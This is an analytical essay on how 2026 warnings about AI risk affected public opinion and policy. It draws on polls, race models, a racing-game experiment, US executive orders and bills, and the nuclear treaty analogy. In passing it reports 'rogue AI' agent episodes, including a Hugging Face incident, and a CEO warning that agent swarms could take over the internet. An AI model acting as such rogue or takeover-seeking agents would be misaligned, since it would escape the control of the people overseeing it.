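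Most of the warnings came from inside the industry. Current and former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind accused the leading companies of developing AI recklessly and risking human extinction. The resignation of Jacob Coxon, a safety researcher who had worked at both Anthropic and OpenAI, attracted particular attention. On 12 September the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for a slowdown. Dario Amodei of Anthropic warned that swarms of AI agents could take over the internet in as little as six months (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*). *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI companies all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours that day.

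These warnings probably prompted YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*, which the polling company introduced that month as a look at public opinion after a week of warnings. If warnings did make Britons more worried, those from employees and company heads were mostly responsible. Andy Burnham agreed in parliament that September that AI posed risks to national security, but his warning about a tipping point came more than two months later.

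In the United States, President Trump dismissed warnings of extinction and resisted a slowdown, much as Eisenhower had played down Sputnik while others warned about it. American polls from that autumn therefore measure opinion after industry had warned the public and the government had reassured it. Kahn mentions one official warning, but it came from China, whose top spy said AI could endanger the Communist Party.

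Company heads are unusual messengers because they were warning about their own products, which will lead some people to believe them and others to suspect a trick. In a Politico poll of 2,064 Americans taken from 13 to 15 September, about half thought that AI leaders who warned of extinction meant it, while 26 percent thought they wanted to make their products seem more powerful or important (The Express Tribune, *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity*, 2026). Experts quoted in PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) suggested that the two companies were seeking public favour and the chance to set the terms of their own safety rules. A government has no product to sell, but people may suspect it of wanting more power.

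### What changed after the warnings

Polls taken after the warnings found widespread concern and strong support for rules. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, 73 percent of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, and 86 percent supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) described an October poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, in which about 8 in 10 said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, published on 18 September, reported that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

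Concern may have been just as high before the warnings. In December 2025, before Jacob Coxon's resignation became public, YouGov found that 75 percent of Britons were concerned that AI could eventually threaten humanity.

Comparing different pollsters' figures can mislead even about the direction of change. In May 2026, 71 percent of Americans told YouGov (2026) that AI development was moving too fast. In the Associated Press poll in October, after a month of warnings about extinction, the figure was 64 percent. The difference is more likely to come from the polls' samples or methods than from the warnings making Americans less worried.

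Quinnipiac University Poll asked one question in both March and September. In September, 53 percent of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives and 34 percent expected more good than harm, which the pollster describes as little changed since March. The share who expected harm had been rising before March, according to its March release, *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Opinion of AI was therefore getting worse before the September warnings and had not clearly worsened further after them.

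However, the question was about daily life, and someone who fears AI will one day escape human control may still find it useful at work. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), based on a poll from 18 to 21 September, suggests that other worries did increase. Warnings may have made people more concerned about the risks without changing what they expected from the chatbots they already used.

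YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of American liberals concerned that AI would end humanity rose by 19 points between 2023 and September 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed. A long series of warnings may have caused the rise among liberals, but a change measured over three years can't be attributed to the September warnings.

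British polls from 2023 cover two earlier waves of warnings. Experts organised by the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, warned that year that AI could cause human extinction, and the British government later hosted an international AI Safety Summit. After the experts' warning, YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase* reported that 17 percent of Britons named AI among the most likely causes of human extinction, up from 7 percent in February 2022. But ChatGPT was released between the two polls, which may explain some of the increase. Britons also considered human extinction in their lifetime no more likely than before, so some may have changed which danger they named without becoming more afraid.

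The summit is closer to an official warning, because the government organised it and newspapers again ran many stories about threats to humanity. YouGov's *Public attitudes on artificial intelligence tend to be neutral to pessimistic* reports a poll from that week in which 18 percent of Britons thought first of risks to human survival when someone mentioned AI, while half thought first of jobs and other effects on everyday life. These figures were nearly the same as in an earlier poll, though the question measured what came to mind, not how worried people were.

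| Question | Pollster | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britons who name AI as a likely cause of extinction | YouGov | 7% (February 2022) | 17% (mid-2023) |
| Britons whose first thought about AI is human survival | YouGov | Practically the same | 18% (summit, 2023) |
| American liberals concerned that AI will end humanity | YouGov | 42% (2023) | 61% (September 2026) |
| American conservatives concerned that AI will end humanity | YouGov | 45% (2023) | 44% (September 2026) |
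| Americans who expect more harm than good in daily life | Quinnipiac University Poll | Little different (March 2026) | 53% (September 2026) |

None of these repeated questions was about regulation, so the answers can show whether fear rose after warnings, but not whether people then wanted more regulation.

Much else had also changed by September 2026, and people were more worried about work. Gallup found that 79 percent of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next ten years, up from 73 percent in 2025, with a 13-point rise among adults under 30. McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, reported growing concern in that age group in August, before the resignations. In Britain, seven in ten people were already worried about AI's economic effects in May, according to King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on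 AI and future of work* (2026). Ipsos (2026) found that British anxiety about technology in general was at a record high.

AI agents had also misbehaved in public. Kahn attributes the impact of Coxon's resignation partly to news coverage of "rogue AI" episodes, including an incident at the AI company Hugging Face, and partly to people's own experience of using agents. Anthropic was also about to sell shares to the public, which added to interest in the story. People were unhappy about electricity bills too. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites a poll in which 29 percent said their biggest concern was that AI would raise electricity costs, compared with 21 percent who chose job losses. Even if a pollster had asked about regulation in both August and September, any increase in support could have come from these events as easily as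 from the warnings.

### Little room for support to grow

Warnings also have less room to raise support for regulation when it is already high. The average fear appeal in Tannenbaum's meta-analysis would raise support from 50 to 61 percent. The same effect would add only about 5 points if support started at 86 percent, the level for safety standards in the Quinnipiac University poll. An effect as weak as that of the 2024 article would add 2 or 3 points, too few to detect in most polls.

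Many people also support regulation without fearing extinction. In that survey, 73 percent were concerned about human survival but 86 percent wanted standards, so at least 13 percent of Americans wanted standards without saying they were concerned. That is about half of the 27 percent who were unconcerned or gave no answer. Conservatives were no more afraid in 2026 than in 2023 that AI would end humanity, yet most Republicans preferred mandatory standards to no regulation in the AI Policy Institute's June poll. People can want rules because of fraud, job losses or their children's safety, and a warning about extinction gives them another reason for an opinion they already hold.

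Warnings about misuse may be more persuasive than warnings about loss of control. When a Quinnipiac University poll asked Americans which concerned them more, 52 percent chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33 percent chose AI agents harming humanity on their own.

Measures stricter than safety tests have more room to gain support. In the Politico poll, 48 percent agreed that AI was good enough and that developers should pause to reduce the risks, while 31 percent wanted development to continue. In a Quinnipiac University poll later that month, which offered four options, 30 percent wanted companies to stop building powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47 percent wanted them to slow down. A warning that barely changes support for safety tests could still persuade some of that 47 percent that slowing down is not enough.

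Support for regulation can also be widespread but weak. In June 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed about 10,000 people in five countries, who ranked AI as a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health or unemployment. Legislators can safely ignore a rule that most voters favour but few think about. A warning might therefore matter most by making existing supporters care more, but a survey question that only offers "support" and "oppose" would not measure that change.

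### Doubts about the government as regulator

According to Witte's theory, a frightening message fails when people doubt the remedy, and many Americans doubt that their government can regulate AI. In a January 2026 Fox News poll cited by RealClearPolling, only 36 percent of voters were confident that the federal government could do so properly, compared with 39 percent in 2023. RealClearPolling describes doubt as growing, but each poll had about 1,000 respondents, so a 3-point fall could easily be chance.

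The politicians who would regulate AI are also unpopular. In the Associated Press poll, 67 percent of Americans disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, and few thought either party had an advantage on the issue.

Yet this distrust does not seem to have turned people against rules. Since 86 percent favour safety standards and little more than a third are confident in the government, many must want the standards despite lacking that confidence. The Quinnipiac University Poll's wording may have raised support, because "independent" standards can appeal to someone who trusts neither politicians nor companies. Distrust of the industry also pushes people towards regulation, since a voter with a low opinion of the government may have an even lower opinion of the companies it would regulate. In the same survey, 74 percent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. *New YouGov polls find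 Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* (Hale, 2026) describes a poll in which three in five Britons disliked AI companies.

Doubts about the remedy may matter more when people have to act. In the focus groups that Trippenbach and colleagues describe, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the risk to politics. They often thought it was up to them to retrain or protect their own position, which is practical but puts no pressure on a legislature. An official who wants public backing for a law would need to explain what the law would do and why it would work, as well as how bad things might get. Burnham's November warning did include a remedy, an international compact, but ordinary voters can't do much about that.

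### Warning fatigue

People may stop listening to repeated warnings if the danger does not arrive. The clearest evidence comes from tornado warnings, a very different field. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found in 2009 that tornadoes in the United States killed and injured more people in areas where more of the earlier warnings had been false alarms, probably because residents had learned to take warnings less seriously.

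There is little sign yet of general fatigue about AI. Fatigue with extinction warnings should have lowered concern among both liberal and conservative Americans after 2023, but concern rose in one group and held steady in the other. Terror alerts also still raised concern for a few days at a time years after 9/11. The 26 percent who regard extinction warnings as marketing may have grown cynical, but Politico's poll does not show whether they used to take such warnings more seriously.

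New events can also make an old warning persuasive. Kahn points out that better-known people had said much the same as Coxon for years with far less effect. By September 2026 the public had read about AI agents that had behaved badly, so the claim that humans might lose control of AI no longer rested only on predictions.

Most warnings about AI have no date, whereas a tornado warning expires within hours and everyone can see whether the tornado came. The lack of a date protects AI warnings from being proved wrong, but it also makes it easier to put off dealing with the danger. In a 2023 study by Choi, people saw greater risks in AI when its effects seemed near than when they seemed distant. Amodei's warning about the internet was unusual because it covered a fixed period, the six months from September 2026 to March 2027. A date that close should make people take the danger more seriously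 now, but Amodei may lose credibility if March passes without a takeover, even though he said only that one could happen by then. If AI companies slow down and no takeover happens, the public will not know whether the warning was wrong or helped prevent one.

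## Does alarm make AI development safer or more dangerous?

Public alarm affects safety only if it changes how companies or governments build AI, and that change could make AI safer or more dangerous. Worried voters may demand rules and safety tests, and worried governments may agree on limits with their rivals. But a government that fears losing a race may decide it has no time for tests. Most voters prefer safety rules to speed when pollsters make them choose, but voters don't decide when a company releases a model.

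Nobody has traced the effect of an official warning about AI through to the safety of a finished system. The nearest evidence comes from mathematical models, an experiment in which people played a racing game, and a few cases in which governments changed policy after a warning. Of these, only the recent policy changes are direct evidence about AI warnings.

### Talking about a race

Describing AI development as a race may do harm even if no race exists. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, argued that such talk, like a real race, could encourage developers to cut corners on safety or make conflict more likely. They also looked for other ways of describing AI development that would encourage cooperation.

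Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh returned to the subject in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025). Transformer reports that he considers the story of a race for decisive advantage dangerous because it is inaccurate and could become self-fulfilling. If American officials hurry because they believe China is racing, Chinese officials will see this and have a reason to race.

Some evidence suggests that the story misrepresents China. Transformer reports that the AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive AI strategy, never mentions AGI and concentrates on spreading AI through industry. The Chinese government also has not pooled the country's computing power, as a serious state project to build AGI would require. But the heads of several Chinese AI companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, have said they want to build AGI. The National Institute for Public Policy, an American defence think tank, also sees China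 as a determined competitor. It argues that China knows it is behind in several critical areas and would gain if everyone else slowed down while it sped up (NIPP, 2026).

An anecdote in Transformer suggests that an American warning can weaken the case for caution abroad. Samm Sacks, a China specialist, was at an AI conference in Shanghai in July 2025 when the White House published its AI Action Plan. A Chinese participant said the plan's first line, about a race for global dominance, made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is only one remark, but it describes what Ó hÉigeartaigh fears.

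A blog post by AI Impacts, a research group, distinguishes between a situation that really rewards whoever finishes first and one in which people only act as if it does. If the rewards are real, each country has a strong reason to keep going whatever the other promises, but if they aren't, officials who dismiss a treaty as hopeless may be giving up too early.

### Capability, safety and hostility

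Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, used game theory to work out how much safety competing teams would sacrifice if the race were real. In their model, each team has a capability, which is a random number between 0 and some maximum. It then chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is

score = capability − safety

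and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works. If the winner chose 0.7, there is a 30 percent chance of disaster.

A working AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's working AI is worth 1 minus the hostility between the teams, so teams don't care who wins when hostility is 0, and think a rival's success is as bad as a disaster when it is 1. Each team chooses the safety level that is best for itself, given what it expects the others to do.

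For example, two teams might have a hostility of 1 and a maximum possible capability of 2, with Team A's capability at 1.5 and Team B's at 1.2. If each team knows only its own capability, its best choice is a safety level of half that capability, so A chooses 0.75 and B chooses 0.6. A wins by 0.75 to 0.6, with a 25 percent chance of disaster.

Now suppose that each team knows the other's capability as well as its own. B could abandon all precautions and score 1.2, which would beat A's 0.75. To be sure of winning, A has to cut its safety to 0.3, which also gives it a score of 1.2, and the model awards ties to the more capable team. The chance of disaster rises to 70 percent because A learned that B was close behind.

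The same knowledge makes the race safer if B is weak. If B's capability is 0.3, it can't score more than 0.3, so A can take every precaution and still win with a score of 0.5. The chance of disaster then falls to zero. If A didn't know how weak B was, it would stay at 0.75 and run an unnecessary 25 percent risk of disaster.

Averaged over all possible pairs of capabilities, knowing the other team's capability does more harm than good in this example. The chance of disaster is 33 percent when teams know only their own capability and 42 percent when they know both. It is zero when they know neither. A team that knows neither has a 50 percent chance of winning. Cutting its safety by 0.1 would raise that chance by about 5 points, but would add a 10 percent risk of disaster to the half of races it was already going to win, which cancels out the gain.

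The formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* give these chances of disaster for a maximum capability of 2:

| Race | Teams know no capabilities | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, hostility 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, hostility 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, hostility 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Halving the hostility between teams almost halves the danger of the race. Adding teams makes the race much more dangerous in this case, and what the teams know about one another then matters less.

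Armstrong and colleagues' model suggests how false and accurate government warnings might affect safety, though they don't discuss such warnings themselves. Suppose officials warn Team A that B has a capability of 1.2 when it really has 0.3. A cuts its safety from 1 to 0.3, and the chance of disaster rises from zero to 70 percent even though B has not improved. Accurate news that B is far behind would make A more careful.

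A warning about AI's dangers would make a disaster seem worse compared with losing to a rival. Suppose each team values victory at 1, and both a rival's victory and a disaster at 0. If a warning persuades both teams that a disaster is worth −1, losing to the rival is halfway between disaster and victory. In the model, this is the same as lowering hostility from 1 to 0.5, which reduces the chance of disaster from 42 to 23 percent when each team knows both teams' capabilities. However, the warning has to convince the people who run the projects, so convincing voters may not be enough.

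The model assumes that every precaution costs speed, which Abiri would dispute. It also assumes that the team with the higher score always wins.

### When it helps to know about a rival

Luck matters in research, and a team that is slightly behind often makes the discovery first. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck to the model with a number they call decisiveness:

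chance of winning = e^(decisiveness × own score) / (e^(decisiveness × own score) + e^(decisiveness × rival's score))

A team whose score is 0.1 higher than its rival's wins 52 percent of the time when decisiveness is 1, 65 percent of the time when it is 6, and almost always when it is 50.

More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting corners is more likely to help a state win. Decisiveness also determines whether it is safer for states to know each other's capabilities. In one example, with a hostility of 0.9, this knowledge made disaster more likely only when decisiveness was above about 6. Below that, two evenly matched states had less to gain from cutting corners, while a state that discovered it was far ahead could still be careful without much risk of losing.

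Whether AI is a decisive race is hard to measure. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that states see a race as decisive when they expect fast progress and are confident about what success requires. By 1942, for example, American and British officials had a much clearer idea of how much uranium an atomic bomb needed. Officials who expect AGI within a few years, and think enough computing power will produce it, may see AI the same way. Official messages can also make defeat seem worse. Foreign Affairs' *The Myth of the AI Race* describes the Action Plan as treating AI as a contest with one finish line and one victor, which corresponds to high hostility in the model.

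In another version of the model, the losing state can also cause a disaster. States then take fewer precautions, because a state's own caution protects it less. This version probably fits AI better, since a badly tested model from the second-best laboratory could still do great harm.

Learning that a rival is far behind may not be reassuring if the rival is desperate. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models when a state uses a new technology before it knows how to limit the risks. When hostility is moderate, a state that is behind uses the risky technology only if it catches up. But according to Emery-Xu and colleagues' summary of the result, a larger gap increases the danger when hostility is high. An American announcement of a huge lead could therefore make American developers more careful and Chinese ones more reckless.

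Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their model with four historical cases. In one, South Africa built nuclear weapons in secret, and its rivals did not start a race because they did not know how far it had got. In another, the missile race, the Soviet Union boasted of a lead without proving it, and by 1961 the United States had built 40 long-range missiles while the Soviet Union had 4. The cases fit the model but don't test it, because the researchers chose them as illustrations and included only one for each combination of information and gap.

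### An experiment with 338 players

Real people may not behave like the teams in these models. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited people online and paired them for a race in which each player ran a company and chose safe or unsafe development every round. A safe move took the company forward one step, while an unsafe move took it 1.5 steps and earned more points immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each further round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. The company that went furthest won 100 points, and players who tied shared them.

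Players who won or tied could then suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned. The chance of a setback was the share of the player's moves that had been unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60 percent, a player who made three unsafe moves in nine rounds had a 20 percent risk.

The rules give players a strong incentive to take a small risk. Over nine rounds, two players who always move safely get 59 points each. If one of them makes a single unsafe move, that player wins by half a step and earns about 110 points. Even in the highest-risk group, the chance of losing those points is only 10 percent. But if both players in that group choose unsafe moves every time, each can expect only about 7 points.

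Before collecting data, the researchers registered two main predictions. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and people's general attitude to risk to predict how they played. Neither prediction held. Unsafe moves were almost equally common at both risk levels, and people who liked gambling did not make clearly more of them.

The researchers added the 10 percent group after seeing how people had played. According to their tables, unsafe moves were more common in this group, although a figure caption gives the opposite result. The group also took part months after the experiment began, so the level of risk may not explain the whole difference.

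Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 players. The clearest was that players tended to match their opponents. In the most detailed analyses, the odds of an unsafe move were 1.8 to 1.9 times as high if the opponent had just made one. At those odds, someone who would otherwise play unsafely half the time would do so about 65 percent of the time. Simpler analyses gave a higher odds ratio of 2.3 to 2.4, but the type of analysis that the researchers had registered in advance gave only 1.3, which narrowly missed statistical significance.

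Some of this pattern may not be imitation. If one player's recklessness provokes the other, and the first player then stays reckless, the first will appear to be responding to the second. Fernández Domingos and Han warn against reading the figures as cause and effect.

The evidence that falling behind made people reckless is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players had moved safely, each step of lead lowered the odds of an unsafe move by about a quarter in one detailed analysis, but this effect was only just significant, and it was not significant in the other analysis. When a player had just made an unsafe move and the opponent had not, the estimate reversed, and players who were ahead were slightly more likely to move unsafely again. Falling behind may therefore tempt cautious people to take risks but have little effect on those who are already taking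 them.

Individuals playing a game for points are a poor substitute for states. The players were strangers who acted as companies and decided alone, without advisers, voters, courts or a legislature to restrain them. They could not negotiate, inspect each other's work or sign an agreement. They could see exactly how far ahead their opponent was and how much risk the opponent had taken, while governments have to guess from spying and public claims. A setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas an AI disaster could hurt both countries and everyone else, which might make a government more careful. The experiment also included no warnings. It offers some evidence of how recklessness might spread between competitors, but it didn't test whether an official's claim that a rival is being reckless would have the same effect.

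### How Trump shelved and then signed an AI order

American policy since 2025 gives more direct evidence, because officials there responded to both kinds of warning. At first the race argument prevailed. President Trump repealed many of his predecessor's AI safeguards within hours of returning to office, on the same day that DeepSeek released its R1 model. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said that R1 showed Trump was right, because the old order had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same". But R1's release can hardly have caused a decision made that day. The race with China gave officials a good argument for something Trump was already doing.

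The administration changed course after a warning about AI's dangers. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model that could apparently find security flaws in much of the world's software. According to *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (O'Brien, 2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, the outgoing chair of the Federal Reserve, soon called the heads of Wall Street firms to an urgent meeting to warn them about the model. The White House then prepared an order under which companies could voluntarily show new models to the government before releasing them.

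Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May but cancelled the ceremony. He told reporters, "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," and said he didn't want to get in the way of that lead. Fortune (2026) attributes the cancellation to last-minute lobbying by David Sacks, who had left his White House post in March, and by Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, whose companies both develop advanced models.

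Twelve days later, Trump signed a similar order without a ceremony. If developers agree, the order gives the government up to 30 days to examine the most advanced models for national security risks before release. Scientific American's *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* calls the order a fundamental change from the earlier hands-off approach. The White House played down the change, saying it was not overseeing all new models and that doing so would have "chilling effects on free speech and innovation".

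The race argument delayed the order but didn't stop it. The argument may also have weakened the order, since some people in the industry had expected a longer review, but O'Brien could not establish how much the signed order differed from the one Trump had rejected. Semafor's *Trump postpones signing AI and cybersecurity order* (2026) shows that the rejected version was already voluntary, so lobbying in May cannot explain why companies are allowed to refuse.

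The order's effect on safety is also uncertain. Anthropic was already limiting Mythos to selected partners before Trump signed the order. A voluntary review will matter most if it catches dangers that a company has missed or would have preferred to ignore, but a company that prefers to ignore a danger can decline to take part.

### Bills in Congress and a compact from Britain

Congress also became more active after Mythos. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes a remarkable shift in the debate about AI policy, most visible among Trump administration officials who had spent months dismissing national security risks. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act. Bullock judged it the best federal plan yet for overseeing the most advanced AI, but thought that as written it would do more harm than good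 because it would override so many state laws.

On 23 July, seven weeks after the draft appeared, Obernolte and Trahan introduced its core as the FRONTIER Act, with four cosponsors from both parties (*Congress moves at tech pace*). The bill would require large developers to publish reports on their models and undergo independent audits, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*.

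By early December, Congress had three major proposals, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies, though most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

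None of these proposals is law. Trump could repeal the old safeguards with a signature, whereas a bill needs a majority in both houses and usually the president's agreement. A president worried about China can therefore remove rules much faster than legislators worried about AI can create them. However, some deregulation also needs Congress, such as the ten-year ban on state AI rules, which failed in the Senate.

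Andy Burnham's proposed Manchester Compact would need the agreement of other governments. The Prime Minister's Office said it would cover human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. Britain plans to pursue it through the G20, which includes the United States and China. If both signed, each could be less afraid that its own caution would let the other win. In the race models, that fear is the main reason for cutting corners on safety. But a promise of human oversight would reassure a rival only if somebody could check that it was being kept.

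Earlier alarm about AI led to international meetings whose effects did not last. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes a time when OpenAI called for government licences for powerful models and governments gathered for an AI Safety Summit. Later meetings turned to investment, adoption and national independence in AI. CSIS still sees an emerging consensus on one rule, that developers should publish and follow a plan for managing the risks of their most advanced models. The earlier alarm may therefore have had some lasting effect through state and foreign laws.

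A direct agreement between America and China looks less likely. Ferguson (2026), a historian at Stanford's Hoover Institution, saw little sign in June of an AI arms control agreement between them. However, Transformer mentions a Wall Street Journal report that the two governments were considering official talks about AI, with Bessent leading the American side.

### Kennedy's warning about nuclear weapons

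An official warning about nuclear weapons came before a successful agreement to limit their spread. In March 1963 President Kennedy said that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and called this the greatest possible danger. Five years later the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to build them, accepted inspections and received help with civilian nuclear power. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, fewer than Kennedy warned of.

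Kennedy's warning was only one cause of the treaty. Ireland had proposed a similar agreement at the United Nations in 1958, and China's first nuclear test in 1964 made the danger more obvious. The United States and the Soviet Union also had a selfish reason to agree, because the treaty let them keep their nuclear weapons while other countries gave up the right to build any.

Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that the treaty also worked because everybody could see how far ahead the nuclear powers were. Most other countries had little hope of winning a race and more to gain from the technology they received in return. Even Argentina and Brazil, which had the technical ability to build a bomb, decided not to take the risk, though North Korea, which was far more hostile to its rivals, went ahead.

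The treaty is therefore a better model for stopping AI from spreading than for slowing the leading countries. It did not end the race between the two superpowers, and the Soviet arsenal kept growing into the 1980s. A similar AI treaty might keep dangerous models away from small states and terrorists while America and China kept competing.

AI would also be harder to inspect. NIPP argues that governments are wrong to treat AI as a weapon that inspectors can count, because it is a general-purpose technology and the real contest is over chips, factories and skilled people. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) also concludes that traditional arms control is poorly suited to AGI, and discusses alternatives such as an "AI cartel" that would separate military from civilian uses. But there may be a partial solution, because inspectors could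 try to count two of the physical things on NIPP's list, large numbers of advanced chips and the factories that make them.

### Why some warnings lead to restraint

These cases differ in what officials said was dangerous, in the remedy they proposed, and in whether they were right.

| Warning | Danger | Remedy | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaither Committee, 1957 | Soviet lead in missiles | More weapons and shelters | Higher defence spending |
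| Kennedy, 1963 | Spread of nuclear weapons | Limits on who has them | Non-Proliferation Treaty |
| White House, 2025 | Losing the AI race | Fewer rules, tighter chip exports | Looser federal AI policy |
| Bessent and Powell, 2026 | Cyberattacks using AI | Better defences | Voluntary review of new models |
| Burnham, 2026 | Loss of human control | International compact | No agreement yet |

Warnings about a rival came before an arms build-up and looser rules, while warnings about a technology came before attempts at restraint. That fits the race models, in which fear of losing reduces safety and fear of disaster increases it. But the pattern comes from only five cases, and officials may have chosen warnings that suited policies they already wanted, as Trump's administration seems to have done in 2025.

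Whether a warning makes AI development safer may depend as much on the remedy an official proposes as on the danger. Officials can use a warning about China to argue for export controls or for deregulation. Kennedy's warning was also partly about other countries, but he presented the spread of nuclear weapons as a problem that the superpowers shared. An official could describe AI in the same way, as something that neither America nor China wants terrorists to have. We can't tell from these cases whether that would work, because each official named a danger and a remedy that naturally went together. Researchers could separate the effects of the two in an experiment by giving all participants the same warning about China, then giving some a call for fewer rules and others a call for a treaty.

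A warning's accuracy does not by itself determine whether governments respond with a buildup or with restraint. The committee was wrong about the Soviet lead, and its warning led to unnecessary weapons. Kennedy's prediction did not come true either, perhaps because governments acted to prevent it. In the race models, even a true warning that a rival is close can make both sides less careful. Accuracy matters more to whether the response was worthwhile, and a false claim that a rival has almost caught up is especially harmful because it can reduce safety without any benefit in return.

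It may also help if people outside the government can check a warning. Anthropic gave technology companies and banks access to Mythos so they could see what it did to their software. This may be one reason an administration that had dismissed predictions of danger for months took this warning seriously. Claims about a rival's secret progress are much harder to check, as the missile gap showed.
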